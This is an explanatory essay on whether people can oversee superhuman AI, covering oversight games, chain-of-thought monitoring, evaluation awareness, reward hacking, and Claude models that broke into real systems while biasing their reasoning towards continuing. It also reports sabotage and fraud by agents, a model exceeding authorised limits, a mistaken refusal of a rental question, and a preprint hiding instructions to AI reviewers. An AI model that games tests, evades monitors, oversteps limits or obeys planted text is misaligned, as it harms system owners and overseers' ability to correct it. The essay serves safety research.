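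Other researchers accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and study how much a stronger system can learn anyway. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, is the best-known experiment. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to do a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 consistently did better than the small model, so it had not simply copied the labels. When the researchers rewarded it for sticking with its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

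The researchers warned that their set-up might be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had learned from a lot of human writing about such tasks, but no human writing would show a superhuman system how to do superhuman work. A more capable student might also get better at predicting its teacher's errors and start to reproduce them. Wen and colleagues later gave their automated researchers a version of this problem, and the results were better in the laboratory than in production. Even if the method fully succeeded, people would have a system that gives better answers than they can, but no new way to check any particular answer.

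### How far behind an overseer can be

Engels and colleagues measured what happens to oversight as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results from past games. If the overseer has rating E_G and the system it oversees has rating E_H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven, or about 9%.

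General ability and skill at oversight differ, so the study rated each model on both. For general ability, it used Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. For oversight, it had the models play four games against each other and calculated how their ratings in each game rose with general ability. In principle, a model needs some minimum ability before it can play a game at all, and at some point further ability stops helping, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

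| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's success when 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | hide among five villagers, who try to identify and eliminate it | 13.5% |
| Debate | persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hide a flaw in a program that still passes its normal tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company during a simulated five months | 9.4% |

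Debate looks by far the best, but a judge 400 points behind did little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A more hopeful result is that judges chose correctly more often when they were more capable, while greater capability did not help debaters win. Debate may therefore suit a good judge facing very persuasive systems.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as saboteurs, but only because their altered programs worked more often. When a program worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss the flaw if a stronger model had written it. This result may not carry over to real sabotage, which could be spread over many files, because the programs tested were short and their flaws were often obvious to people.

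All four success rates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Such chains help only in games that favour the overseer. The table gives an example in which the target system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point to a model's rating in the game. It compares a game that gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent, enough to win 97% of the time, with a game that favours neither side.

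| Steps in the chain | All steps succeed, 600-point advantage | All steps succeed, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

In the favourable game, going from one step to four nearly triples the chance of success. Going from four to eight slightly lowers it, because the number of steps doubles while the risk at each step falls by less than half, from 9% to 5%. In the neutral game, every extra step only adds another chance to fail. Developers who plan to rely on a chain should therefore first find forms of oversight in which an overseer would nearly always beat an equally capable opponent.

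The study shows that the result depends heavily on the task, even when the gap in general ability is the same. Its percentages don't estimate whether people would lose control of a real system, because AI models played both sides and the misbehaving ones were instructed to deceive. The calculation for chains also treats the steps as independent, but like handovers, they may not be.

### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

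The main difficulty in checking the work of human-level copies should be its volume, and random sampling handles that well. If one piece of work in a thousand contains sabotage, a random sample of 3,000 pieces has about a 95% chance of including at least one sabotaged piece, whether the copies produce a hundred thousand pieces a day or a hundred million. Sampling is much less useful against a single disastrous act, which people would almost certainly miss unless they or their AI reviewers checked everything.

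People also have to do the checking. Anyone can find out whether a scientific paper exists, yet about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that didn't, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* described by Retraction Watch. The researchers used AI to help audit nearly 2.5 million papers, which shows how much AI reviewers can ease the problem. But AI reviewers can be fooled in new ways. An investigator found that one preprint told AI reviewers to give it a good review, in tiny letters hidden by matching the colour of a graph.

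Checking a sample of the work fails when reviewers can't recognise the flaws in it. If they notice only one flaw in ten, they need ten times as many samples, and if they notice none, no sample is large enough. This is the main reason to treat superhuman work differently.

The line between work people can check and work they can't doesn't exactly match the line between human-level AI and superintelligence, though. OpenAI's mathematical model falls well short of superintelligence as most people define it, yet specialists already struggle to understand some of its proofs. But a superintelligence could produce a Lean proof that a cheap computer could check. Whether people can verify work depends on the task as well as the system, and a system whose abilities vary across tasks will produce some work that people can check and some that they can't.

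A large volume of human-level work can also become impossible to understand. Suppose ten thousand copies of an AI spend a month building on each other's software, using concepts they invent as they go. A good engineer could learn any one part, but the copies might have replaced it before she finished. Slowing the copies down would solve this, but it might not make superhuman work understandable. It is therefore still useful to distinguish work that is too much to check from work that people can't understand when deciding whether extra time will help.

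People who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge how the system arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt said that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder without these records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a later OpenAI report of a further decline in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. If this continues, people will be less able to see how systems reason as the work itself becomes harder to check.

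Irving points out that all the evidence about oversight comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. His organisation therefore plans to study small experiments and mathematical models in which the supervisor is weaker by design. These might show that a method of oversight fails once the AI surpasses its supervisor, which would give developers a reason to abandon the method before they depend on it. He doesn't expect this work to prove that a superintelligence would be safe.

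## Whether good behaviour below human level carries over above it

People who can't check a superintelligence's work have to rely on it to behave well. Developers have to train and test that behaviour in weaker systems first. Safety therefore depends heavily on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in one range of situations carries over to situations outside it.

### Irving's phase shift and Amodei's optimism

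Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI. As Irving recalled in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Amodei expected in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a "phase shift" between human level and superintelligence, and all the data developers have comes from below that shift.

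The shift he means is a change in who supervises the training. Up to human level, people can tell good answers from bad ones and correct the model. Above it, models increasingly have to judge the work that they and their successors learn from. If a model is good enough by then, it might correct its remaining flaws and improve with each round, but otherwise it might reward its own bad behaviour and get steadily worse. Irving thinks either could happen, and that some training methods may end badly however good the model is at the start.

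Amodei's own writing is more cautious than the blackboard version. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, which mostly explains values and describes a character instead of listing rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is fairly optimistic that this training will hold up in new situations, because training at the level of character "generalizes well", but says nobody can know for sure. Much like Irving, he also thinks hidden flaws are especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than people, since it then has many more ways to act, including ways to deceive them.

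Amodei and Irving still differ over how much to rely on generalisation. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, although he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Irving is much less confident in the companies' plans. In a short part of his earlier essay, Amodei argues against people who consider disaster inevitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that this part sometimes attacks a strawman. Amodei's arguments there don't answer Irving, who never claims that disaster is inevitable.

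The companies haven't settled on one kind of character training either. According to Irving, OpenAI uses many more rules than Anthropic and puts more weight on deferring to people. Both approaches produce fairly well-behaved models today, so we can't tell from those models which approach would better preserve good behaviour above human level.

### Sparrow and the weak Go opponent

Irving's distrust of generalisation comes partly from training models himself. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that mainly answered factual questions. The team had trained it fairly successfully not to say racist things, and then trained it on some poetry so that it could write poems too. It still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

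His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a much more capable model would surely realise that a rule against racism covers poems. Irving agrees that better models probably generalise better, but he has seen current ones make odd mistakes. When he asked Claude Fable, a 2026 Anthropic model, a mundane question about his rental contract, it refused, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. The model erred on the side of caution, so this is weak evidence of danger. A better answer to Reed is that a very capable model would understand that the rule covers poems but might still break it.

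Sparrow's failure was easy to find because anyone could read the poems. But Irving expects more trouble above human level, based on an analogy with the board game Go. A program that trains only against one opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger player. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed his own game getting worse when he played weak opponents too often. Similarly, a model that learns from reviewers less able than itself may learn what gets past them instead of what is good.

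This could make behaviour change suddenly even if oversight gets worse only gradually. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed and are approved 60% of the time. If reviewers catch 80% of work that only looks sound, faking is approved 20% of the time, and training favours honest effort. As reviewers catch fewer fakes, training continues to favour honest effort until they miss more than 60% of them, and then it favours faking.

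A model with firmly honest habits might hardly ever try faking, though, and training can't reward behaviour that never occurs. This is probably the best argument for Amodei's approach, since a good character formed while people can still check the model's work might keep later training on course. Irving similarly hopes for a "basin" of good behaviour, in which a model that starts close enough to behaving well is drawn towards behaving better.

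### Why alignment allows fewer retries

The Go example also suggests that weak supervision would hold back a model's abilities. A model that learned only to impress its reviewers might become very persuasive but remain poor at science. Irving accepts that this could make progress slower than he expects, but he thinks developers would eventually notice a weak model and fix it. He says DeepMind's AlphaGo once seemed superhuman in games against itself and its earlier versions, but then a human player beat it easily. The team adjusted the training, and the program later beat the human.

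A serious alignment failure may leave nobody able to make that adjustment. To illustrate, Irving supposes that developers of superintelligence fail 20% of the time at capability and 20% of the time at alignment. A capability failure wastes one generation of models, while an alignment failure lets the model take over the world. Over five generations, the developers would lose one on average to capability failures, and their chance of avoiding a takeover would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

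This argument treats every alignment failure as a takeover, but real ones have been far milder. Irving accepts that developers get more than one try, because they can learn from current models. But he finds the results so far discouraging. Companies have worked hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and the models they release still do it.

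### The older argument and its premises

Irving's worry has a longer history. In 2022, Nate Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they couldn't learn from a failure that killed them. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith used the term "dangerous input" for any situation in which an AI has a real chance of disempowering humanity. The AI must reject that option the first time it arises, having learned only from situations where it didn't exist.

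The argument combines several premises:

- some AI systems will eventually have a realistic option to take over;
- developers can't find out beforehand how the systems would respond to it;
- systems whose aims are somewhat wrong would use the option;
- the systems' abilities will carry over to the new situation better than their good behaviour;
- people couldn't undo the result.

Carlsmith asks people who doubt that AI could ever take over to consider the rest of the argument separately. Someone can think an AI is very unlikely to get a chance to take over and still find it alarming to depend on its restraint if it did. The premise that people couldn't undo the result is true of a complete takeover almost by definition, but not of most smaller failures. The other premises depend more on evidence.

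Developers can stage a fake opportunity to take over, but this may not show how a system would respond to a real one, because the system may recognise the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run in 2025. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

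Tests are still useful when a model recognises a moderate share of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it considers real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its developers will see it misbehave 8% of the time, which is close to the truth. If it recognises 99% of them, they will see it misbehave only once in a thousand tests. A model may notice a test without writing that it has, so the true recognition rate could be higher than the measured one. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at spotting tests, which makes this premise much stronger above human level.

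**Whether a flawed system would seek power.** Carlsmith points out that not every agent would seek power, even though power helps with many goals. To seek it, a system has to plan coherently, care about what happens in the world, and care over a long enough period for power to be useful. Becoming president, for example, wouldn't help someone get a cup of coffee in the next five minutes. The system's other options matter too. Security checks and the law, as well as honesty, may keep an employee with access to the company accounts from stealing. Such external obstacles weaken as AI gets further ahead of people, so a system might behave differently even though its motives hadn't changed.

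The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that models will mostly train on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument". A plan that takes years can consist of parts that each take less than a week, so a model that handles such parts well and corrects its mistakes might complete the whole plan. Short training tasks may therefore not limit what a model can do. But the more reassuring part of Shah's argument was that a model trained on them wouldn't have goals that take years to achieve, and this objection doesn't refute that.

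Irving also sees no natural point at which a slightly misaligned model would stop misbehaving. A model that cheats on small tasks has no obvious reason to start behaving well when larger opportunities appear. But cheating to finish a task is very different from wanting power over everyone, so the model has no obvious reason to become more ambitious either.

**Whether there must be a single decisive moment.** Carlsmith thinks humanity could lose power without one system or one choice causing it, though the phrase "first critical try" suggests both. When a listener at his talk pointed out that humans never rose up against chimpanzees in a single event, he agreed and said that AI systems might compete, trade and form alliances with each other until people had no power left.

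A gradual process would give people more chances to learn. If AI systems first attempted a takeover when their chance of success was 5%, people would survive 19 out of 20 attempts and could change how they trained the next systems. Systems that waited for better odds wouldn't provide that warning, and many small losses might never look serious enough to act on. So the argument doesn't require a decisive moment, but it still requires a point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes.

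### How trained character has held up in new settings

The premise that abilities carry over better than good behaviour is the easiest to test on current models, and the results are mixed, partly because models pick up traits in clusters. Someone's opinion on one political issue often helps to predict their opinions on others, and models learn many such patterns from human writing. Training that changes one trait can therefore change several.

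Irving describes a study in which Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the model also started to praise dictators. He says OpenAI has found that training on good behaviour likewise improves behaviour elsewhere. At Anthropic, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, it misbehaved in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating on those tasks was welcome. Training can evidently change a model's character well beyond the training tasks, but developers can't always predict how.

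In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed evidence about models outside their usual setting, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic studied three of the models in depth, partly by restarting them from points in the original record with altered evidence.

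| Model | How it understood the situation | How it responded to different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it |
| Internal research model | It ran many checks and wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the internet | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued |
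| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised this |

Anthropic first thought the models simply believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A model can therefore also have the reverse of the evaluation awareness problem, treating a real situation as a test because that suits its task.

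This was a serious failure to carry good behaviour into a new setting. Anthropic's checks before release missed it, and had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. The mistaken internet connection can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

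The incidents look less like the start of a takeover because the models kept working on their assigned tasks, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little opportunity to do anything similar.

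Later models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the models hadn't trained on. This supports Amodei's view that developers can improve a model's character and that the improvement carries over. However, the 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took the harmful action only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

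Researchers have also found failures outside hacking exercises. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes situations. These case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

A model with better character may still not be safer overall. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far and also the one with the greatest alignment risk. It can do more damage than earlier models, its methods are harder to follow, and people have more reason to let it work alone. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected harm is ten times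 greater.

Newer models don't always behave better either. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI found this problem before release, but a system far above human level might pass such tests and misbehave later, or do harm inside the company before release.

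### What could narrow the gap

Results from weaker models are most useful when whatever caused them would also be present in stronger models. The Go result depends on the gap between player and opponent, so researchers can study it with weak players and even weaker opponents. Good behaviour is harder to learn from, because a model may behave well only while people can correct it or while it couldn't get away with anything else. Developers could at least predict how each new model will behave in unfamiliar situations before they test it. If those predictions kept failing from one generation to the next, there would be little reason to trust one about superintelligence.

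Irving's organisation, Resolution, wants to find problems that today's best models are too weak to reveal. He gives an example from OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. One successful tactic was to make a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would ask where. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses in the rules but not this one. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. Experiments with current models could easily have missed the problem, because the models' arguments become incoherent after a couple of turns.

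Resolution also plans to use theory, which Irving thinks AI companies have neglected because experiments have worked so well. One project would reduce modern training to a simple mathematical model, in which an AI learns from human text and then repeatedly from text it generates itself. Researchers could check whether the model reproduces known effects such as subliminal learning, in which an AI that likes owls generates lists of numbers, and another AI trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. If the theory explained such effects, it might also predict which training methods preserve good traits. AI could speed up this work, since computers can check proofs.

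A related experiment would train a small model many times, saving perhaps 1,000 versions during training. Researchers could then map where training branches towards good or bad behaviour and look for signs that a branch is near. Irving thinks gentler training may help keep a model on a good branch. He cites research in which training models to be consistent made their written reasoning less open, while a lighter method avoided this problem.

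None of this would directly test a superintelligence, and a simple theory could leave out what matters most. Developers would therefore learn more from a clear failure than from a success. Irving also notes that human-like traits can't pass unchanged into a superintelligence, so researchers would have to work out what a trait such as honesty becomes in a mind that behaves very differently. He doubts that anyone will manage to specify a superintelligence's goals precisely in time. If safety requires that much precision, he says, "we're not going to make it". He hopes that a wide range of good starting points would be enough.

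## How far superior ability turns into power

If good behaviour doesn't carry over to superhuman systems, the harm depends on how much those systems can achieve against people's wishes. Sceptics expect chance, institutions and the physical world to limit them. Researchers have measured how much greater ability helps in several fields, and the effect ranges from overwhelming to barely detectable.

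### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows an unusually clean test of how large a disadvantage superior ability can overcome, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have trained versions of it for these "odds" games.

In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played 31 games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The team estimates that a person needs a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master, to break even at this handicap, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, when Leela gives up a knight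 instead.

People do much worse with less time. In games with about three minutes a side, Leela without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The team estimates that the longer time limit is worth about 600 rating points, enough to score 97% against an otherwise equal opponent. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost a fast match 9.5–4.5 when Leela played without a rook and another 14–2 when it played without a knight (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). But in a slow match against Leela without a knight, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading 4–3 with one game left (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

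Skill can make up for even more than a rook when time is short. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the longer of the two time limits, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. However, a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games in their life beat Leela after roughly ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Exchanging pieces whenever possible helped, because Leela wins by creating complications until its opponent makes a mistake, and it can't create many with few pieces left.

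According to the same essay, online results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder version, and many copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem results are more reliable because the players had plenty of time and could win prize money.

More calculation didn't always make Leela better at odds chess. Ordinary chess programs choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, which works poorly when they can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela's earlier search method stopped improving after about 10,000 positions per move at rook odds, and after only 800 at queen odds. Beyond that, Leela started to play like an ordinary program. A new search method made it about 150 rating points stronger against people online. Beating people from a bad position therefore takes knowledge of the mistakes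 people make as well as calculation. Leela's developers could study more than a million online games to improve it, but an AI couldn't get that much practice at a takeover.

Chess is also a limited guide because its rules never change. A player losing to Leela can't ask a friend for help, consult another program or unplug the computer, but people facing a hostile AI could do all of these things. The rules also restrict Leela, which can't bribe its opponent or invent a new piece.

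### Persuasion

Persuasion has no fixed rules, and it matters much more for power. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something non-political.

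The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Those debaters then moved opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI.

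When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from giving people more information faster, and there is little sign that it understood them better.

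AI was also better at persuading people to give away real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is only partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, because they were predicting whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests, which is much harder than persuading them to give a few pence to a children's charity.

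When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

The hardest part of persuading a whole country might be getting people to listen. A million copies of an AI could hold 100 million 14-minute conversations in just under a day, but only if 100 million people agreed to talk to them. These experiments don't show how many people would agree, because the participants had signed up for paid studies.

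### Hacking

Hacking can turn ability into power without anyone's agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks on their own. An attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

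These networks are easier targets than a well-protected company because they are small and the model starts with access to them. AISI notes that they also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that models can carry out a long attack, but not that they can do so while somebody is trying to stop them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face managed this against a real company for a while, until it locked them out.

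### Forecasting

A system that could predict elections, markets and wars would have an advantage in almost any conflict. But even a perfect forecaster can't use information that doesn't exist yet. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Researchers often grade forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected scores, where lower is better, are:

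- 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a forecaster who correctly says 70%;
- 0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22 for one who says 60%.

The better forecaster is only slightly better by this measure, because most of the error comes from chance. The difference could still be worth a lot of money. If other people bet as though the chance were 60%, the better forecaster makes an average profit of 10 cents on each contract that pays a dollar if it wins, and could make thousands of such bets. But a takeover would be more like a single bet, which the better forecaster would still have a 30% chance of losing.

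AI has more room to outperform people where the information exists but people use it badly. For example, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

### Laboratory biology and software

Some work depends on skilled hands and living cells as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people with almost no laboratory experience do such work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

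Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

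The trial can't rule out a useful benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025 and often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, so newer ones may help more. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A superintelligence might get around novices' lack of lab skills by hiring or deceiving trained technicians, which this trial didn't test.

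Software needs no laboratory, but people still slow its development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the latest tools, recorded changes to code rose by 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

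Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. To see how much this matters, suppose that the two are equally important at one stage of production and that human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies its part of the work by X, the stage's output is multiplied by

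(½ × X⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling AI's part then raises output by 21%, while increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. Extra copies soon add almost nothing to output unless they can also do the reviewing.

The study isn't an experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. An AI that wrote hacking tools for itself wouldn't need reviewers or customers. The need for them would therefore slow an AI's legitimate business more than it would hinder an attack.

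### More copies or a better mind

Whether the human-level scenario is as dangerous as the superintelligence scenario depends partly on whether many copies of a human-level AI can match a more capable one. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so the last two columns of this table are informed guesses.

| Field | Main limit | What more human-level copies would add | What a better mind would add |
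|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at odds | thinking | a little | much more |
| Hacking | thinking, until defenders notice | a great deal, if failed attempts cost nothing | more, if one alarm ends the attack |
| Forecasting | information | more data and more bets | better use of the data, but no knowledge of chance events |
| Persuasion | other people's consent and attention | more conversations | no clear benefit so far |
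| Laboratory biology | physical time | little without more laboratories | possibly fewer experiments |
| Commercial software | human reviewers and customers | little | possibly code that needs less review |

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against tens of thousands of people, who discussed and voted on each move online. Together they played far better than most of them could have alone, and the game was close for a long time, but Kasparov won. A large group can catch simple mistakes, but voting can't easily produce an idea that no one in the group has had.

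Copies are much more useful in hacking. If each attempt on a network succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten copies have a 97% chance that at least one gets in. A better mind with a 90% chance on a single attempt would do slightly worse. But if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders and they block the rest, the copies' chance falls to 30%, while the better mind's remains 90%. Good monitoring therefore protects much better against many mediocre attackers than against one excellent one.

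In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that a second factory doubles production, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. Shared biases would also limit what copies of one model could add. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Trammell treats smarter systems as a separate way to speed up research, so the limits on using more copies don't necessarily apply to them.

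### Whether superhuman systems could remove the limits

Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much different fields of research would gain from extra intelligence. In his model, the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. A superintelligence could change that last factor by finding a different way to do the work.

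A medical project might require two years of thinking and eight years of experiments that have to run one after another. Unlimited human-level copies might do the thinking almost instantly, but the project would still take eight years. A better mind that thought no faster than a human but needed only half the experiments would finish in six. One that was both faster and better would finish in about four. The better mind's advantage depends on how many experiments it can avoid, and nobody knows that number for most fields.

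Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers now have to test improvements over several rounds, but an accurate computer simulation of the factory would let them test many ideas at once. Someone would first have to build the simulation and check it against the real factory. This could take a long time in biology, where researchers understand much less about the systems involved.

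Other limits would remain even if AI needed very few experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because specialised materials need supply chains and new products must comply with regulations. A perfect design for a new computer chip is of little use until someone builds the machines to make it. Regulation is a much weaker limit than a shortage of materials, because a system that wanted to take over could ignore the rules or persuade a government to relax them.

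These limits may also slow defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Physical limits would therefore delay an AI that needed its own factories and power stations, but they could also delay the response to a weapon that didn't need them.

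### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could learn a lot about these limits before anyone builds a superintelligence. The case for fearing superior ability would be stronger if models completed attacks on networks like AISI's against skilled defenders who could respond to alarms. The most informative persuasion test would compare successive generations of AI at the same writing speed and message length. If newer models kept getting more persuasive, their gains would come from more than speed. Lasting effects on people who weren't paid to listen would be more worrying still. A larger biology trial with current models could show whether the benefit in 2025 was small because of the limits of laboratory work or because the models used then were too weak.

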